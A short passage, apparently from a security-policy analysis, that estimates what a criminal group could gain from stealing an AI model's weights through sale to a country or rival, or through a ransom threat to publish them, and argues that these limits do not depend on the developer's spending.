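Whether the group can find a buyer matters far more. Banerjee suggested that another country might pay $100 million or more for a stolen model. A one in ten chance of such a sale would add $10 million. The rival could in principle pay up to $800 million, but it would have to trust an anonymous seller who could offer the same file to its competitors the next day. The group might instead threaten to publish the weights unless the owner paid a ransom. The largest ransom payment that the security company Zscaler had found by 2024 was $75 million, and a one in ten chance of matching it would be worth $7.5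 million.

None of the three limits depends on what the developer spent. If it had wasted money and spent $1 billion to produce the same weights, the rival could still gain up to $800 million, which would then be less than C.
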